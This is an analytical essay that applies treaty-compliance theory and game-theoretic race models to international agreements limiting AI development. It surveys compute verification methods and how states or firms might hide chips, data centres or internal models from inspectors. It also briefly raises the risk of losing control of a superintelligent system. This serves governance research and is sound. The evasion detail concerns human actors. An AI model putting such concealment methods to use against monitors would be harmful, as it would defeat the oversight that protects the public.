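Most states keep most of their treaties, and formal penalties are rare. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993) concludes that penalties do little to explain this record. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and officials then follow them by routine, since recalculating the advantage of every rule would take a lot of effort. On this view, most breaches occur because the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the money or administrative skill to comply, or the required change takes longer than the treaty allowed, rather than because the state chose to cheat. The remedy is to manage compliance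 by clarifying rules, publishing data, settling disputes and helping states that fall behind. Sanctions hurt the states that impose them, and governments seldom agree to use them.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high and that enforcement has played little part in it, but they reject the conclusion that enforcement is unnecessary. States often sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, and such treaties need no penalties. The need for penalties depends on a treaty's depth, meaning how far it moves states from what they would otherwise have done. A deeper treaty offers larger gains from cooperation but also a stronger temptation to cheat.

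An example shows why compliance rates cannot answer the question. Suppose two states each promise to cut their weapons by x units more than they would have cut anyway. Each unit the other side cuts adds 4 to a state's payoff, and its own extra cut subtracts x². If both comply, each gains c = 4x − x². A state that secretly makes no extra cut gains a further g = x². The condition for cooperation with perfect monitoring, δ ≥ g/(c + g), then becomes δ ≥ x/4. With noisy signals and a shared penalty, the ratio of the detection rate to the false alarm rate, q/p, must exceed 1 + g/c.

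| Extra cut x | Gain from cooperation c | Gain from cheating g | Smallest δ | q/p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |

Almost any government would keep the shallowest treaty, even under very poor monitoring, but that treaty delivers less than a fifth of what the deepest one would. Negotiators who know they cannot enforce a cut of 2 may settle for 0.2. An observer who then sees perfect compliance could wrongly conclude that a cut of 2 would also have held. The cap on nuclear tests that barely disturbed the American weapons programme may have been a similarly shallow treaty.

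The four procedures give each side some support. Russia's breach of the Montreal Protocol fits Chayes and Chayes's account well, because Russia's collapsing economy could not pay for new factories and Russia reported the problem before the deadline. But the treaty also required more of Russia than of richer states whose chemical companies already sold substitutes, so the breach came where the treaty required the most change, as Downs and colleagues would expect. Russia received help and faced export limits at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. The timing suggests that the help mattered more, since production continued for more than four years under the export limits and ended after donors had agreed to pay for the closures.

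The banana dispute supports the case for enforcement. The European Union was able to change its import rules and, after so many rulings, knew what they required. It held out while it could block the rulings, and gave way two years after American retaliation began. Both sides also had other reasons to settle.

Any increase in breaches after the Appellate Body stopped working could have come from weaker enforcement, since losing states could now block retaliation, or from a trade war that was already under way. Washington had begun to impose sweeping tariffs in 2018, more than a year before the court stopped working, and other governments had begun to respond. This makes it hard to use the court's end to test whether retaliation keeps governments in line.

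Iran's case fits neither account neatly. From 2016 until 2019 the IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. Iran began openly exceeding the limits about a year after the United States left the agreement and restored sanctions. Iran had the means to comply and the numerical limits were clear, so bad drafting and incapacity explain little. The threat of UN sanctions did not stop it. The loss of the promised benefits is a better explanation. It matches the condition δ ≥ g/(c + g), in which a fall in c makes cooperation harder to sustain, as does a rise in g.

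Russia's conduct under New START was also deliberate. During a war, it stopped allowing inspections, which would have let American officers into its nuclear bases, but said it would keep to a limit that its forces already roughly met. Downs and colleagues' argument predicts that a government that no longer fears the penalty will drop burdensome duties like the inspections and keep the easy ones.

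Management therefore explains one of the four cases well, and penalties clearly helped in another. Deterrence had already failed in all four, since a government deterred by the threat of a penalty leaves no dispute to study. The cases therefore cannot show how many breaches the threat prevented. They do suggest that the parties to a treaty should find out why a state is in breach before they respond. Punishing a state that cannot comply achieves little, and a government that has chosen to breach, as the Soviet Union did when it built the radar at Krasnoyarsk, does not need technical assistance.

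### A long future and hard bargaining

A longer future helps cooperation by giving a cheat more to lose. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that it also gives governments more to bargain over before they sign. There are usually several possible agreements, and different states prefer different terms. If the agreement will last a long time, so will the advantage of getting the better terms.

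Fearon models cooperation in two stages. The states first hold out against each other until one concedes on the terms, then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the resulting agreement. A simple version shows how the stages conflict. Suppose one possible agreement gives A 3 a year and B 1, and the only other gives A 1 and B 3. Both sides get nothing until one concedes.

A state that holds out for another year forgoes the 1 it would have received under the worse terms. If its rival concedes during that year, it gains an extra 2 a year from then on, worth 20 in total at an interest rate of 10 per cent. Each state is therefore willing to wait if the other has a 5 per cent chance of conceding each year. The chance that one of the two concedes is then about 10 per cent a year, so the standoff lasts ten years on average. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the extra 2 a year is worth 40, so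 each state is half as likely to concede in a given year and the average standoff lasts twenty years.

When the two sides are more patient, an agreement is easier to enforce but takes longer to reach. The delay also depends on how unequal the possible terms are. If each of the two possible agreements gave 2.2 to the side it favoured and 1.8 to the other, the average standoff at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year would last only about thirteen months. Negotiators can avoid most of the delay if they find terms close to an even split, or a side payment that makes up the difference.

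Fearon thinks this may help explain long standoffs in trade and arms control talks. It is hard to prove in any single case, because governments also delay when they distrust each other or do not want an agreement at all. Washington and Beijing met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023 but have never begun negotiating limits, and any of these explanations could fit. The Arms Control Association reports that, according to Donald Trump, when he asked China to stop building weapons, it asked whether he would give up 2,000 of his own. That is a dispute about terms, although China's answer may also have been a polite refusal.

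Making an agreement temporary can lower the stakes, because the side with worse terms can reopen them later. But enforcement weakens as a fixed end date approaches. New START had a fixed end date, with a single extension of up to five years. The Iran resolution had one too, and the Europeans would lose the snapback if they did not use it by October 2025. An agreement that continues unless a party gives long notice would avoid a known end date, and scheduled reviews could still let the parties adjust the terms.

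### Strict penalties or many members

A government that dislikes the penalties in a draft treaty can stay out. Suppose membership is worth 2 units a year, and a state with a weak administration has a 30 per cent chance of missing its target in any year, however hard it tries. If the penalty for each miss is 10 units, the state expects to lose 3 a year and will not join. A state with a 5 per cent chance of missing expects to lose only 0.5 and will join. The strict treaty therefore attracts states that were already likely to comply, which makes its compliance record look excellent.

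A treaty can also lose members after they join. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited industrial countries' greenhouse gas emissions. Under rules its members adopted later, a country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30 per cent. Canada was heading for a large excess and announced its withdrawal in December 2011, so it never faced the penalty. In 1993, North Korea had likewise responded to the demand for a special inspection by announcing that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

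The WTO's cap on retaliation makes membership safer for governments that expect to break a rule occasionally. The Montreal Protocol instead used a trade ban to penalize governments that stayed outside. In the example, if outsiders lost 1.5 a year from a trade ban, the weak state would join even with the strict penalty, because it would lose a net 1 a year as a member. But it would still miss its target three years in ten, so a trade ban works best when combined with help in meeting targets. A ban also needs members that control most of the trade, and Montreal's would have had little effect if the main producers of the chemicals had stayed out.

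Some treaties increase their demands once states have joined. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 its members agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996, a deadline Russia missed. Starting with modest demands attracted more members and allowed time to develop substitutes. The same approach would be riskier for an agreement whose members could do irreversible harm while the limits were still loose.

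## What can be observed of AI development

An agreement on AI could limit the size of individual training runs, the total computing power a state or company holds, certain kinds of research, or the deployment of models that have not passed agreed tests. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, which need large buildings, cooling equipment and a great deal of electricity. Research needs people and smaller experiments, so outsiders have much less to find. Anyone can see a product a company releases, but not a model it keeps for its own use.

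Most proposals therefore start with the chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives the main reason: chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to control than data and algorithms.

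### How large a breach has to be

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Four of them would ban training runs that use more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). The limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach each limit if its chips averaged 40 per cent of full speed. Chip numbers are in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100 is a data-centre chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed.

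| Limit on one training run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 80 years | 8 years | 10 months |

A monitor that can find only sites of 10,000 chips or more could verify compliance with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but not with one of 10²⁴, because 1,000 chips would exceed that in a month. Lower limits may become more important because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation.

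Hidden sites are only one way to cheat. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, list four things that a monitor must establish:

- Declared computations did what their operators claim.
- Declared models have the required properties.
- Declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- No large undeclared data centres exist.

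A party that cheats will choose the breach that is hardest to detect, so deterrence depends on the detection rate q of the weakest of these four checks.

The main methods compare as follows. The column on false alarms is mostly inference from how each method works.

| Method | What it detects | Likely false alarms | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Missing or diverted chips | Broken, lost or resold chips | How much computing power a state has, and where | Could start soon, but would miss some existing chips |
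| Inspecting data centres | Undeclared chips and tampering | Repairs and poor records | The site's layout and security | Almost immediate |
| Checking declared computation | Large jobs that operators hide or misdescribe | Results that do not repeat exactly | Models, data and code, unless both sides trust the computers that do the checking | Needs years of research |
| Devices on or near chips | Relocated chips or forbidden work | Slow networks and faulty devices | Rough location, or far more if a device has a back door | Simple versions are close; secure ones need years |
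| Satellites, power data and spying | Large undeclared sites | Factories and cryptocurrency mines | Little from satellites, possibly anything from spying | In use now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any breach that staff know about | Mistaken or malicious reports | Whatever staff know | Almost immediate |

### Tracking the chips

Monitors would begin with a census of existing chips, based on manufacturers' records and owners' declarations. They would then follow each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a registered data centre, and make random visits to check that it was still there.

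New chips are relatively easy to follow because few companies can make them. ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, three firms make high-speed memory, and TSMC produces almost all advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments could halt production at any factory they could not track.

Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research institute, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace much of the remainder but to leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports a more hopeful estimate by the AI Futures Project, that the United States and China could together track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. That would still leave about 300,000 of the 20.2 million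 missing. A party that held all of the missing chips could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in just over three months if each matched an H100.

The smuggling of chips to China is the closest thing to a field test of chip tracking, because the smugglers were trying to hide. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and press investigations of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It estimates the true total at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000. Investigators and reporters therefore found evidence of a little under half the smuggled computing power on the median estimate, and less than a fifth on the highest. The chips were smuggled past American export controls, which Beijing had no duty to help enforce. Tracking under a treaty would work better if both governments helped, and perhaps worse if one of them organised the diversion.

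### Inside a declared data centre

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, look for signs of tampering and install cameras. But most chips that run finished models can also train new ones, so a count does not show whether the operator is keeping to a limit on training.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describe a form of accounting that could fill this gap. Combined with the sensors that Baker and colleagues propose, it would work roughly like this:

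1. The data centre keeps a log of what its chips do.
2. Inspectors pick some entries and repeat parts of them on computers that both sides trust.
3. If the results match, the inspectors calculate how much chip time the logged work should have taken.
4. They compare this with the chip time available, using sensors such as power meters.
5. The unexplained remainder must be too small for a banned training run.

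In a very large data centre, even a small share of unexplained chip time can be too much. If inspectors can explain 95 per cent of the chip time at a site with 100,000 chips, the rest equals 5,000 chips working full time, enough to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in about two months. But if the inspectors treat every gap of that size as a breach, they will accuse honest operators whose chips ran less efficiently than expected. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also expects that checking only totals, such as the share of chip time used for training, will not be sufficient.

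Monitors could detect a large training run without seeing any code by watching power use and network traffic, since the chips in such a run exchange data at very high rates. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would work against a state that disguised its activity. They are more hopeful about limiting the network connections. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, enough to send text to users but not to join a large training run. An inspector would then need to check the cables but not the software.

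### Devices on or near the chips

Timing a chip's replies to signals from servers around the world can help to prove where the chip is. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. Heavy network traffic can make a chip look farther away than it is. Someone who extracted the secret key with which the chip signs its replies could make it look nearer. According to MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of the 2024 report, current chips are not secure enough to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key.

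More ambitious designs add a small secure processor to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared work and report only whether they matched, or it could block forbidden work. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues expect that, without substantial further research, cheats will be able to get round such devices.

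Rival states would also suspect each other of building in back doors. In *Part III* of a series on these devices, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest using two processors, one from each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ, but a fault in either processor would then look like a breach.

Aarne and Petrie also propose that inspectors thoroughly test about one finished device in a thousand. The inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one compromised device if a manufacturer had compromised 1,000, but only a 1 per cent chance if it had compromised ten. Secretly training a large model would take many compromised devices, but stealing a model might take only one.

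### Looking from outside

A data centre becomes harder to recognise as it gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts. It needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

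Koopmanschap and Barten's main test case is a program by Joshua Clymer that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. They conclude that outsiders can find most sites down to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody actively conceals them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. If a state does conceal its sites, they cannot rule out hidden ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to hide.

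*Is a pause enforceable?*, a short summary of a longer paper, infers that a pause in AI development seems enforceable as long as dangerous training needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. This may be too optimistic, because a government that broke a pause would almost certainly try to hide the site, and the summary says that concealment might raise the figure. The paper acknowledges that the figure rests on a single analysis of public data and that intelligence agencies may do better. Its four small sites are also too few to show where detection starts to fail.

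Outside observation would also produce many false leads. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories draw large, steady amounts of power too, as do cryptocurrency mines, of which US officials have identified 137. Suppose satellite images and power records each wrongly flagged 5 per cent of innocent sites. If their errors were independent, both would flag only one innocent site in 400. In practice, a factory that needs heavy cooling often uses a lot of electricity as well, so combining the two would help less. Obtaining power records also requires the help of local utilities, and a site with its own generators might not appear in them.

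### People who know

Whistleblowers could reveal breaches that leave almost no physical trace. Suppose that each person who knows about a breach independently has a 0.3 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 95 per cent if 1,000 people know and 14 per cent if 50 know.

This calculation assumes that people decide independently. A government can choose loyal staff, keep each of them ignorant of the wider project and threaten anyone who talks, so the true chances could be far lower. Baker and colleagues say that how well whistleblowing works depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. They suggest programmes that accept only narrow, confidential reports, to protect unrelated secrets.

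### How ready the methods are

Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty might have to cover that work. Under these conditions, they judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. States would have to install special hardware in their data centres and build a shared data centre that each side had checked. Agreements to pool resources for a common project can already be verified, while detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons could be verified only to a limited extent even after five years.

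Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will on both sides but also expect well-resourced governments to try to cheat. They find that most of the methods they study need years of research, but they think states could probably verify many agreements very soon if they had to, because inspectors with enough access can often make up for missing technology.

The two reports disagree more about what governments would allow than about the technology. Some checks can start at once if inspectors may enter every important data centre, but if the agreement also has to protect military secrets, the parties have to wait for devices that can check a computation without revealing it. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, so it has a reason to present verification as feasible, though it is open in its report about how much is missing.

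Practical experience of locating data centres from outside is limited. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI maps sites in the United States from satellite images, building permits and local records. The sites in Epoch AI's worldwide catalogue hold about 15 per cent of leading AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so this figure is not a detection rate, and it does not show what a monitor could find in a country that kept its permits secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also treats satellite images as one method among several.

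The field that would develop better tests is small. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, by nacicankaya, describes a workshop attended by about 40 people as the first of its kind on verifying AI treaties. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many of the necessary technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls for a team to try to defeat verification methods and publish the results, including failures. Without such tests, designers have little basis for estimating how often a device would catch a determined cheat.

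### What is hardest to see

A handful of people running experiments far below any proposed limit may find a better training method, which they can then pass on as a few pages of text or code. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two include monitoring where AI researchers work, and this would show only who had changed jobs or dropped out of sight. Learning what they were working on would require interviews, whistleblowers or spies.

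Unobserved research can gradually make a limit on computation obsolete. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take 1,250 in three years, and a site of that size is much harder to find.

Aarne and Petrie reply that the same advances help developers with more chips, who would stay ahead and could use their better models to build defences. This reply is reasonable if the agreement lets supervised developers keep advancing, but weaker if it halts development completely, because nobody could then lawfully stay ahead of a secret project.

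Training spread across many small sites is another difficulty. MIRI has drafted an agreement that would require states to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) found that a cheat might still train a large model by combining sites below that limit. MIRI responded by adding a limit on memory, which it estimates would nearly double the cost of evasion and force a cheat to use five times as many sites. It considers such a network highly unlikely to stay secret, because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of locations. This is plausible, but the estimates rely on a simulation that extrapolates to larger distributed training runs than anyone has tried.

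Even a well-known company in a registered data centre can have models that outsiders never see. It may use them for its own research long before releasing anything, and Baker and colleagues note that tests on public products would miss them. A dishonest developer might also give inspectors a different model from the one it uses. Secure hardware could eventually show that the two were the same, but the inspectors would still need good tests. MIRI wrote in 2026 that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

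### What this implies for p and q

The assessments do not support numerical estimates of p and q for any of these limits, so the following table is based on judgement. It assumes that the parties accept chip tracking and regular inspections, and that inspectors can visit a suspicious site before anyone counts it as a bad signal.

| What the agreement limits | False alarm rate p | Detection rate q |
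|---|---|---|
| Training runs of about 10²⁷ FLOP | Low | Fairly high, but uncertain if a state hides a site |
| Training runs of 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP | Moderate, because small discrepancies matter | Low at hidden sites, possibly high at declared ones once accounting works |
| Total computing power | Low to moderate, depending on records | High for new chips, lower for chips made before the agreement |
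| Certain kinds of research | Probably high, because banned and lawful work look alike | Low unless somebody talks |
| Public release without tests | Very low | Close to 1 |
| Internal use without tests | Moderate | Low without access to data centres and staff |

With the payoffs used earlier, c = 2 and g = 1, a shared penalty can deter cheating only if q/p exceeds 1.5. A ban on research might not meet this condition. If investigators suspected 20 per cent of the laboratories that broke the ban in a given year and 15 per cent of those that kept it, the ratio would be about 1.3. For a cap on very large training runs, the ratio could be at least 6 even with q as low as 0.3, provided that p was no higher than 0.05. However, the required ratio rises with g, and secretly training a much more capable model could bring a gain far larger than 1.

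Negotiators who want to restrain research may therefore do better to limit the chips it uses. A chip limit would leave much small-scale work unrestricted, but outsiders could check it at least in part, which they can hardly do with a limit on research itself.

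## Whether there is time to answer a breach of an AI agreement

Finding a breach protects an agreement only if the other parties can still respond. The United States had six years to object to the radar at Krasnoyarsk because it was unfinished. A party that broke an agreement on AI might gain a lead that the others could not close.

### A breach that ends the game

The strongest argument critics make against a pause in AI development is that a breach could succeed before anyone can respond. Cooperation in a repeated game works because the other players can punish a cheat in later periods. But at some level of capability, the leader's AI systems might speed up its own research so much that rivals can no longer catch up. The first party to reach that level would have no later penalty to fear. It may also get there in secret, since forbidden research can look like ordinary product or safety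 work until it succeeds.

A party that keeps the agreement can therefore never rule out that its rival has already started. It loses everything if it stays paused while its rival races, but only the benefits of the agreement if it races when its rival has not started. Each side knows the other reasons this way, so both start at once, and a pause gives the most reckless party the best chance of winning.

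The argument needs more than a game that may end. If an unrelated event has a 5 per cent chance of ending the relationship each period, a discount factor of 0.9 falls to 0.855, which is still far above the one third that the standard example requires. Cooperation fails when a party can end the game by cheating and come out the winner. That requires three premises:

- At some level of capability, a lead becomes permanent.
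- A cheat can get from the agreed limit to that level before the others find out and respond.
- The cheat can expect to enjoy its victory.

Katzke and Futerman reject the third premise. They argue that losing control of a system powerful enough to defeat every rival army would also threaten the state that built it. Rivals who learned of such a project might attack it before it was finished. Even if the project succeeded, it would put enormous power in the hands of the few people who ran the system.

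They illustrate the resulting trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table swaps these last two figures, which would make holding back best in every case and contradict their text.) A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability x expects 10x from holding back and 2x + (1 − x) from racing. It should hold back if x is at least one ninth, so verification can be far from perfect. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, x would have to be at least one half.

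These payoffs also reverse the argument from the worst case. A state gets 1 less than it could have had if it holds back while its rival races, but 8 less if it races while its rival holds back, so a government that wants to minimise its greatest possible regret should hold back.

But danger to humanity does not guarantee such payoffs. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligent system, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it races. On these figures, verification would change the decision if it cut the 20 per cent chance to below 10 per cent.

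### When a race can ruin both sides

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government to make them.

In the model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed s between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When it is above the threshold, a disaster may strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at a proportional rate α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it at a smaller rate β.

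Suppose that the firms start level with each other and with the safety threshold, and that the risk of disaster above the threshold is a constant λ per unit of time. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow at the rate s(α − β) and they run no risk. If both race, their profits grow at α − β until disaster strikes. With a discount rate of r, each unit of current profit is worth

1/(r − s(α − β)) if both pace, and 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) if both race.

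Pacing is therefore worth at least as much as racing when λ ≥ (1 − s)(α − β).

A firm that slows down alone gives up more, because its rival keeps advancing. If a leading firm expects its rival to race whatever happens, slowing to the pace of safety reduces its profit growth by (1 − s)α, so it will slow down only if λ is greater than (1 − s)α. The two thresholds divide the possible levels of risk into three regions. The table uses values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and s = 0.5), which put the thresholds at 0.5 and 1.

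| Risk λ | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing, while racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium |

If the risk rises as the firms move further above the threshold, the same test applies to an "effective" risk, the constant level at which racing would be worth as much as it is under the rising risk. Faster safety progress, greater danger and greater patience all favour pacing. In the middle region, both firms may race even though both would be better off pacing, as often happens in repeated games.

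The firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race for ever if either departs from the agreed speed. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, as long as the risk never exceeds (1 − s)α, firms that start level can pace permanently if and only if doing so is worth at least as much as racing.

No threat could deter a firm better than the threat to race, because a firm can always secure the racing payoff by racing. A firm that races sets the frontier itself, so it faces the same danger as in a joint race, and its rival's capability is never higher than it would be in one. Each firm will therefore race, whatever the other threatens, if racing has a higher payoff than pacing. If pacing has the higher payoff, a firm gains nothing by speeding up, because its rival sees this at once and races too. The firm that cheats never has a period of one-sided advantage, so g in the ordinary deterrence test is in effect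 zero.

A threat of permanent racing is believable only if risk is below the limit. Above it, a leading firm would rather slow down than race, so it would not carry out the threat. Pacing can still last there, because the leader prefers to wait for safety and its rival to catch up. But pacing has to begin early, because if capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, waiting is so costly and dangerous that the firms race even under the plan designed for pacing.

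### A breach hidden until deployment

Fudenberg and Koh represent companies' internal use of unreleased models as a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. The rival sees only deployed models, and only these earn profits or create danger. A firm that secretly speeds up can therefore race for a time L before its rival notices, building a lead of (1 − s)L that the rival can never close.

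The firms cannot sustain pacing at any lag if the risk is below the lower threshold, and they can sustain it at any lag if the risk is above the upper one. Between the thresholds, they can sustain it only if the lag is no longer than some limit L*. With the figures in the table, L* is 0.61 units of time when the risk is 0.9, but only 0.09 when it is 0.6. The unit of time is arbitrary, so only the ratio matters. The limit is about seven times as long in the more dangerous race because a firm that cheats there has less time to profit from its lead before disaster ends both firms' profits.

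Outside evaluators who work inside a company and report on its unreleased models would shorten the lag. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to this kind of openness, because each then has less reason to fear a secret race. Their result assumes accurate reports, and one firm's false alarm could start a permanent race.

The model answers the objection only for rivalries in which a leading firm earns more than its rival but can never shut that rival out of the market or escape the shared danger. Fudenberg and Koh thus drop the premise that a lead becomes decisive. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but a government may want a lead for the power it brings over the other side, and the model leaves out this motive.

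### The shrinking response window

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a breach that benefits the cheat. A leading country and a follower agree to stop improving their AI systems for 36 months while continuing safety research. The follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to overtake the leader if it cheated. In Gan's calibration, 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. As the follower closes in, it has less to learn from the leader and has to rely on its own slower research.

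The follower's window is the 12 months in which the leader can still respond to evidence of a breach. This evidence arrives at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. If it arrives within the window, the leader restarts its programme and both countries end up in a race, but if it arrives later, the follower has already won by cheating.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out without an answer gets 3.2, and one that keeps waiting while its rival advances gets 0.6. The gain from cooperation c is therefore 1.5, and the gain from cheating g is 0.7. If the chance of a finding in time is q, a cheat expects 3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q. Complying is at least as good when

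q ≥ g/(c + g) = 0.7/2.2 = 0.32.

When parties could see everything, the discount factor had to reach this fraction. Here the chance of finding out about a breach in time has to reach it instead.

With findings arriving at random, the chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). The condition then becomes

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln(1 + g/c) = 0.383.

With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.383/12, or about 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, monitoring would produce one finding every 31 months on average and reveal 32 per cent of breaches in time. Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27 × m. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m cannot exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

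The time available to answer a breach shrinks during the pause even if everyone complies. Both countries keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. The later a follower cheats, the more computing power it starts with and the less time it needs to catch up, even though the leader's visible advantage has not changed.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
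|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

When the window for answering a breach falls below 6.9 months, the countries lose more from the necessary monitoring than they gain from cooperating. This happens at month 18.9, after which they would rather race and get a payoff of 1.0. The pause in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a Chinese–American agreement, is supposed to last five years.

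The date when cooperation stops being possible depends heavily on assumptions. No agreement is possible even at the start if monitoring costs twice as much, but cooperation remains possible until month 31.8 if it costs half as much. By that month, so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheat could overtake it. A delay in responding or faster growth in computing power would make cooperation end sooner. If computing power doubled every three months, cooperation would end at month 10.9. An agreement that also required the follower to match the leader's safety research could last until month 25.5, because cooperation would be safer and worth more.

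Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The model covers a single review period, which ends if a breakout succeeds. It leaves out renewal of the agreement and the loss of future cooperation as a penalty, both of which could make the agreement easier to sustain. However, it also assumes that every finding of a breach is true. If false findings arrived on average once in 100 months, and each one restarted the race, a three-year pause would have a 30 per cent chance of ending because of a false finding.

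Deterrence in this model also offers little protection if a country tries to break out anyway. At the minimum level of monitoring, the attempt succeeds 68 per cent of the time. Even at the highest level the countries would accept, about half of all attempts would succeed. To cut that to 10 per cent with a 12-month window, they would need about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the highest level they would accept. A government that regarded a successful breakout as the end of its independence might want much better odds, even if it believed its rival had no reason to cheat.

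### Slowing a breach instead of watching for it

Limits on hardware can slow a breach that monitoring would only reveal. If a cheat lacks the chips it needs, its rivals gain time whether or not they notice the breach. In Gan's equations, the window shrinks during a pause only because computing power grows, so an agreement that also froze each side's stock of chips would stop the window from shrinking until better algorithms began to make up for the missing chips.

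Gan compares ways of slowing a follower that races while the leader pauses. Without intervention, the follower catches up in 12 months. Halving the growth of its research capacity raises this to 13.3 months, cutting the speed of its own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5, and halving the rate at which it learns from the leader raises it to 14.9. Keeping algorithms secret may therefore delay the follower more than modest restrictions on chips, at least when the follower depends so heavily on the leader's ideas.

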